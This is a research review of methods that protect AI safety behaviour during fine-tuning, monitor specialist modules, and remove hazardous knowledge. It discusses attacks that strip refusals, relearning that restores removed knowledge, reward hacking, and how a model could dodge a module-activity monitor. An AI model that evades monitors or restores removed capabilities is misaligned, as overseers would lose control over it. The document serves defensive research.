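Elastic weight consolidation, with safety training as the old task, penalizes changes to important weights instead of blocking them. It can discourage changes anywhere along the path that produces a refusal, rather than only in a chosen region. In the two-weight network, $w_1$ and $w_2$ start out equally important to the output, so a penalty would protect both.

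Suppose $w_1$ stays frozen and the developer adds a penalty on $w_2$, with $F$ as its importance and $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty. Training then minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 + 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda F}{2}(w_2 - 1)^2$$

and $w_2$ ends at

$$w_2 = \frac{\lambda F - 1}{\lambda F + 1}$$

If $\lambda F = 9$, the weight stops at 0.8 and the model still refuses, but the loss on the new data falls only from 2 to 1.62. If $\lambda F = 1/3$, the weight ends at −0.5 and the model complies. In this example, the new data directly contradict the old behavior. An ordinary task would conflict less with refusal, so a penalty could protect refusal while interfering less with learning the new task.

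*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts this method and others from research on forgetting to keep models safe during fine-tuning on both harmless and deliberately poisoned data. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) divides the change an adapter makes into a part that affects alignment and a part that serves the task. It applies a Fisher penalty to the alignment part and a different one to the task part, so training on the task can still change the model where safety is less sensitive.

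*Act on What You See* (2026) uses a Fisher penalty to keep one kind of safety training from erasing another. A robot's control model first learns socially acceptable ways to move around people, then learns to slow down or stop when a collision is coming. Both stages train the same adapter. During the second stage, the penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most in scenes classed as safe, where the robot should still move as it learned to in the first stage.

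The quality of a Fisher penalty is limited by the data used to calculate it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures the loss of alignment by how far a model's predictions drift on data that represent the safety behavior, which may not resemble the fine-tuning data at all. A customer's task might include no harmful requests, so good results on it are no evidence that the model still refuses them. The paper's formula for this drift, which is based on the Fisher information, holds only near the original weights, so a long fine-tuning run could move the model too far for the penalty to be accurate.

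### Holding internal signals steady

Since unchanged weights can produce different results when their input changes, some methods protect the signals inside the network instead. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does this for guard models, which screen requests or actions for other AI systems. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty

$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_{j} \left( f_{\ell j}\; u_{\ell j} \cdot \Delta h_\ell(x) \right)^2$$

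averaged over a set of safety examples $x$. Here $\Delta h_\ell(x)$ is how far the internal vector at layer $\ell$ has moved from its value in the original model. Each $u_{\ell j}$ is a direction related to safety, and $f_{\ell j}$ is a weight for that direction, which multiplies the change along it. Although the method calls this a Fisher weight, it calculates it from the average squared activation along the direction, not from gradients. The weights average 1 in every layer, so no layer dominates just because its numbers are larger.

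*RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise keeps the internal components behind refusal stable while the rest of the model adapts. It treats refusal as a small group of related directions, which fine-tuning can shift or distort. Across several model families, the method substantially improved safety after fine-tuning and kept task performance competitive.

These methods fit the earlier finding by Ning and colleagues that protecting features is more selective than protecting weights. But a network's output can change even when its internal signal doesn't. In the two-weight network, the output reversed while the internal signal, $w_1 x$, stayed the same. A penalty would also have to cover the layers that turn the signal into an output.

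### Steering updates away from safety directions

Another group of methods changes the direction of each training step. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 along which refusal is sensitive, the developer can remove that part of the gradient $g$:

$$g' = g - (u \cdot g)\,u$$

For example, if $g = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the step uses only $(0, 4)$. The task loses any improvement the removed part would have brought.

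This protects refusal only for small movements. In the two-weight network, the output at the start is equally sensitive to both weights, so the projection allows training only to raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, $t$. The output is then

$$(1 + t)(1 - t) = 1 - t^2$$

It is still 0.99 at $t = 0.1$, but it falls to 0 at $t = 1$ and then turns negative. Recalculating the direction during training would greatly reduce this drift.

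*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead protects general ability from safety training. Its method periodically estimates the directions that matter for general tasks and removes them from each safety update. This is meant to reduce the "alignment tax", the general performance a model loses when it learns to be safe.

Projection works best when safety and ordinary skills use different directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested whether they do by extracting the main directions of the weight change from safety training and removing them from later updates. The study found no distinct set of directions for safety. If the directions overlap, removing the safety directions also removes some of what the model needs to learn for its task.

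Lee and colleagues tried a projection modeled on Safe LoRA, an earlier method that compares a model before and after safety training to decide which part of an update to keep. The projection restored refusal better than shrinking the whole update by the same amount against ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but did no better against two attacks designed with such repairs in mind.

They also tried removing the two directions in which fine-tuning had most changed each weight matrix. In four models, refusal returned to between 76 and 100 percent. But on Llama 3.1, ordinary changes to the training setup weakened this repair, and an attacker who planned for it defeated it completely.

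The repair could also reduce the model's performance on ordinary tasks. In tests where the training data combined an ordinary task with harmful examples, the researchers removed the fewest directions needed to restore refusal. The repaired models kept 98 percent of their improvement at predicting the task's text, but only 28 percent of their improvement on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's answers match the wording of reference answers. A developer who checked only text prediction would miss this larger loss.

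### A separate set of safety neurons

Some researchers try to reduce the overlap between safety and other skills before fine-tuning begins. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons, making up less than 1 percent of the parameters, that consistently mattered when models handled harmful requests. One of the paper's methods separates these safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that a model uses for general work, so that fine-tuning on a new task disturbs the safety neurons less. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a fixed safety module, calculated from safety data, to adapter training.

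*NeST* (2026) finds the safety neurons and trains groups of them together to strengthen refusal, while freezing everything else, which reverses the usual freeze. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, which discourages the model from refusing everything. NeST then merges the changes into the existing weights, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run. It also records the safety neurons and their groups, which a developer can use to strengthen other versions of the same model after fine-tuning.

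This way, refusal doesn't have to survive every round of training. A company could let a customer fine-tune the model, then restore refusal before deploying it. This works only while the company controls the final step, because someone who downloads the weights can do the last round of training themselves.

### Small safety mechanisms are easier to guard and to lose

A compact safety mechanism gives a developer fewer weights to protect, compare and study. But Wei and colleagues point out that damaging a small share of a model's weights can remove most of its refusals while leaving its general ability largely intact. They suggest that developers could gauge how fragile a model's safety is by measuring how concentrated its safety weights are.

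They also suggest making those weights harder to isolate, for example by integrating them with the weights for general skills, so that an attacker who damaged refusal would also damage the model's usefulness. But spreading the mechanism through the network would make it harder to inspect, and ordinary fine-tuning would probably disturb more of it.

The results on freezing suggest that concentrating a safety behavior in few parameters matters more when attackers edit the weights directly than when they fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning defeated refusal even with 40 of Yi's 48 layers frozen. A compact mechanism is therefore a greater risk in a model whose weights are published. A company that keeps its weights private is less exposed to direct edits, so it may get most of the mechanism's benefit.

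### Comparing weights and switching parts off

The simplest check is to compare the protected part with a stored copy. This takes little compute, is exact, and shows the developer where any weights changed. If all the weights and the software are the same, the model is the same. But a match in the protected part alone shows only that this part would give the same output for the same input. The frozen layers in the experiments by Lee and colleagues would have passed this check, even though the models no longer refused.

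Ablation tests behavior more directly. Researchers have tried it most fully for unwanted behavior, including in GRAFT, where Ward and colleagues deleted one adapter to remove reward hacking and checked whether the remaining weights still produced hacks. They also ran the model with only that adapter active to test whether it could produce hacks by itself. By the end of training on the number game, they found the hacking entirely in the adapter they meant to delete.

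A developer could test a dedicated refusal module in the same way, by turning it off. If the model stopped refusing, refusal would depend on the module. If it kept refusing, other weights must also be able to produce refusals, which is good for safety but means that checking the module alone is not enough. Either result would apply only to the model as tested, and later training could change it.

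Tests of refusal also need to include harmless requests. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried raised refusal of harmful requests to 98 percent, but the model then refused 66 percent of harmless ones too. Cloud and colleagues propose a harder test for removed capabilities, in which developers try to restore them through fine-tuning or adversarial prompts.

### Module activity as a warning

Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could also monitor a module's activity while the model runs. In an appendix, they propose using this to control who can use a sensitive capability. One of their examples is a factory-planning system that could use economic knowledge to manipulate market prices instead of planning production well. They did not test such a monitor.

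Watts and Sokol develop the idea into a full design in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026). They argue that developers need it because recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to read. Reading a router's choices would also be cheap, whereas having another language model read the reasoning can raise the cost of running a model by up to 20 percent.

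In this design, a general module processes each token first and can then send it to specialist modules, such as one for virology or one for cybersecurity. Further shared layers process the result. Labeled experts in the general parts would handle skills such as long-term planning, deception and avoiding detection. During training, labels would determine which modules run and learn, through methods such as gradient routing.

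The monitor would look for combinations of active experts. Virology activity alone might come from a vaccine researcher's request, but it would be more suspicious alongside unusually heavy use of the deception and planning experts. The system could then switch off the virology module, ask for permission before the model uses a tool, or alert staff. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that the signal could be hard to interpret, because a model might use its deception experts innocently, for example to judge whether a web page is true.

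They propose experiments for this design but have not run them, and the evidence from existing models is mixed. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found that the experts Mixtral used differed only modestly between harmful and harmless prompts, which is unsurprising because its experts don't obviously specialize by subject. Deliberate training can produce a clearer difference, as it did in REX, but the REX results are averages over many texts and don't show how often a monitor would be wrong about a single request.

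A model can also represent harmful and harmless requests differently without refusing the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in a Llama 2 model could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy, but the most accurate heads were not the best guide to what made the model refuse. Lee and colleagues found that models that had stopped refusing still represented the two kinds of request differently, as did the original base models, which had never learned to refuse. A monitor based on this difference could detect harmful requests but not predict whether the model would refuse them.

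Watts and Sokol expect that a model could not hide its use of a dangerous capability without losing much of that capability. That holds only if the rest of the network lacks the capability. If virology knowledge leaked into the general module during training, the model could use it without activating the virology module, and the monitor would detect nothing unusual. Penalizing the model whenever the virology module was active could make this worse, because training would then reward the model for handling virology in other parts of the network.

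## What can come back after a capability is removed

If a developer labels every virology text correctly and deletes the module trained on them, the remaining model should have about as little virology knowledge as a model trained on data with those texts filtered out. Anything that restores this knowledge to the filtered model would therefore also restore it after a perfect deletion.

### Retraining a filtered model

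In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, 8 to 9 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the models did no worse on tests outside biology.

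The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method similar to RMU.

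But 10,000 training steps cost little, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is a small obstacle and expect obtaining the texts to be a larger one. Even the WMDP collections and test questions, which are relatively harmless, cost over $200,000 to build.

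Good data is sometimes free, however. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and left all viral proteins out of the training data. Most viral protein sequences are public. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost less than $80.

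In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) doubt that filtering explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found. They trained the published models for 293 steps on the WMDP biology benchmark. The filtered model reached 58.5 percent accuracy on its training questions, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9 percent. After an adjustment that took little compute and changed the filtered model's weights but not its answers, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent.

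On questions held out of training, the adjustment raised the filtered model's accuracy from 45.3 to 54.0 percent, against 60.0 percent for the unfiltered model. With only three runs of each, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The test was also much shorter than the original one, so filtering may still give lasting protection. The result does show that the number of steps a model withstands depends on more than the information it contains. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them in one step.

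### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter can miss a few hazardous sentences in a harmless document, and those may be enough for a model to learn from. The language model GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version they skipped the loss on those tokens, and in another they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

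With the placeholder, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. They got slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects.

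After placeholder filtering, the largest model needed 13 times as many training tokens as an unfiltered model treated with RMU to regain the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. After document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as many. With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover.

Even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens compensated for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also made the model worse at everything else.

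Glarou and Jaggi compared similar methods, also on medical knowledge, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They applied RMU to a model already trained on data filtered by document. The last row is their own method, which suppresses medical knowledge during training on filtered data. The loss columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, before any retraining.

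| Method | Medical tokens needed to recover | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

The model treated with RMU did worst on medical questions, but RMU added little resistance to retraining. A developer therefore can't judge how long a removal will last from how badly the model does before retraining. The last row also shows that a model can resist retraining more than a filtered model does, even if a filtered model is a sensible limit for how much knowledge can be deleted.

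### Facts that return without being taught

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguished recovered knowledge from new knowledge without training a filtered model. They used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

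They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from ordinary training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method tested, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 57.6 percent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of 50.7 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the margin over guessing is about 79 percent of the original model's.

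Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may look more robust when researchers first teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Such tests are common because they are easy to control, but their results may overstate how robustly unlearning removes knowledge learned in ordinary training.

Later methods do much better on the same test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several techniques and compares them with RMU on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions the retraining did not cover. The original model scored 65.1 percent on MMLU.

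| Subject and method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity, new combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology, new combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness of older methods to the directions in which they change a model's activations. Most of the change is along a few directions that many texts share, so retraining on some texts reverses it for the others too. In a simplified model, the share of the change that retraining undoes along one direction is about

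$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 99 percent of the change along the first, it has undone only about 4.5 percent along the other. The new method therefore concentrates its changes in low-variance directions.

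These results weaken the claim that post-hoc unlearning always fails, but they don't prove that the knowledge is gone. The main tests used one kind of retraining and didn't compare against a filtered model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) did include a model trained without the forget data, and it stayed poor at reproducing that data throughout a short relearning test. Performance rebounded after RMU, while the best new variant stayed close to the filtered model.

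A model can also fail to regain a removed capability because the removal damaged the model more broadly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with two versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points on hazardous questions. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

### Choosing the weights before or after training

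Edits to a finished model depend on finding the right weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit. Edits to the parts that look up stored facts resisted relearning better and had fewer side effects than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

Guo and colleagues ran their tests on sports facts and a standard collection of simple facts. The process of looking up a fact is easier to describe than a skill such as designing an experiment, which may draw on many facts and steps of reasoning.

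When a developer chooses which weights will store the knowledge before training, nobody has to find it later, and the rest of the network can learn to work without those weights. Models trained with SGTM, GRAM and NULLs, which all work this way, relearned the removed knowledge at roughly the same pace as models trained on filtered data, whereas REX left much of the biology knowledge outside its removable experts.

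The advantage lasts only if little hazardous knowledge reaches the other weights. When labels are missing, this depends on absorption. Even if little does reach them, deletion removes only what the model stores, and users can still supply hazardous knowledge themselves.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has lost all knowledge of tigers but retains knowledge of cats, size and stripes. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can then reason about tigers. No removal method would prevent this, since a model never trained on text about tigers could do the same. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

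O'Brien and colleagues ran a simple test with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making models much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defenses worked when the models were first fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can read a fact and repeat it. It gives little evidence about whether the model can use a large body of unfamiliar research to plan a project, which is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if the information is easy to find with a search tool, a person could find it without the model.

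More capable models will probably make this problem worse, because they learn more from a few examples and can do more with what they read. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility for models with search tools, but add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitor more to detect. That helps only if someone is monitoring the model and its written reasoning is informative.

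### Working out what was removed

A capable model might also rebuild missing knowledge from related subjects without any help from the user. The experiments with protein models offer some evidence. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning also improved and stayed well ahead.

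So far, increasing model size alone has not closed the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. From the smallest to the largest protein model, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on non-viral ones. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine, and Roland and colleagues found it in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

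In absolute terms, though, the larger filtered models still got better at the missing subject. Rederivation seems most likely in models trained to reason through a problem at length, but none of the experiments used one, so the trend could reverse in more capable models.

Whether a model can work out removed knowledge also depends on the kind of knowledge. It may derive a general principle from related sciences, but it can't deduce the result of a particular experiment or the year an organization was founded. Removing such details should still be useful against a model that reasons well, unless the model can look them up or run the experiment.

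O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't require specific facts. Earlier studies found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Reward hacking is also a tendency, so a model that has lost its reward-hacking adapter could presumably learn to cheat again if further training rewards cheating.

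### Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

In the tiger example, a developer could try to remove "big" and "striped" as well, but the model would also lose its concept of a zebra. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about chemistry, where knowledge that students need can also help someone make a bomb.

The size of this problem varies by subject. Leaving out viral proteins hardly changed how well the protein models predicted non-viral sequences. Medicine and biology were harder to separate. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering added 0.35 units of loss on biology questions for each unit it added on medical questions, in both the smallest and largest models. With added suppression, this ratio fell from 0.26 to 0.14 as the models grew, so removing medical knowledge did proportionally less damage to biology in larger models.

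Filtering tokens instead of whole documents can also reduce the harm. Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens hurt performance on biology less than removing documents did, when both had the same effect on medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, token filtering added more loss on biology, but it also added much more on medicine. The two filters were therefore not equally strong, so the table doesn't necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford's finding.

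Separating knowledge more cleanly within a model's parameters can't help when a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same fact about a virus, because removing that fact would take it away from both. More capable models make this problem worse in one respect, since they can turn more ordinary knowledge into practical help. The developer then has to decide who gets the knowledge, and can do so only while controlling access to the model.

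### Hosted and downloadable models

When a company runs a model on its own computers, users normally can't change the weights. The company can screen prompts for large amounts of virology text, block answers and close accounts. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, says suppression after training could plausibly work only in this setting. Removing a capability adds protection against users who get past the screening, because the model has less to reveal.

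A developer can also deliberately restore knowledge to a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a database of sensitive information. Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing material back into a separate copy of the model, which they expect to be fairly efficient for a developer. A removable module would avoid the extra training. All these arrangements depend on keeping the weights secret, and a company that lets customers fine-tune its model also has to check their training data.

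A downloadable model has none of these outside controls. Someone can fine-tune it, give it documents and remove any classifier that came with it without being observed. The developer also can't recall copies if someone later finds an easy way to restore the knowledge. For such a release, the relevant test is how well the model performs when the capability has been removed and someone then retrains it and gives it documents.

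Retraining may take more compute as models get larger. Restoring the protein model with 3 billion parameters took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), compared with 0.29 to 0.44 for the one with 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but so far it has been small.

They see more promise in controlling the data. When they left out only some virus families, the models did worse mainly on those families, so knowledge of the others did not make up for the missing sequences. Restricting data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore limit what people can restore in a downloaded model, although it can't help with sequences that are already public.
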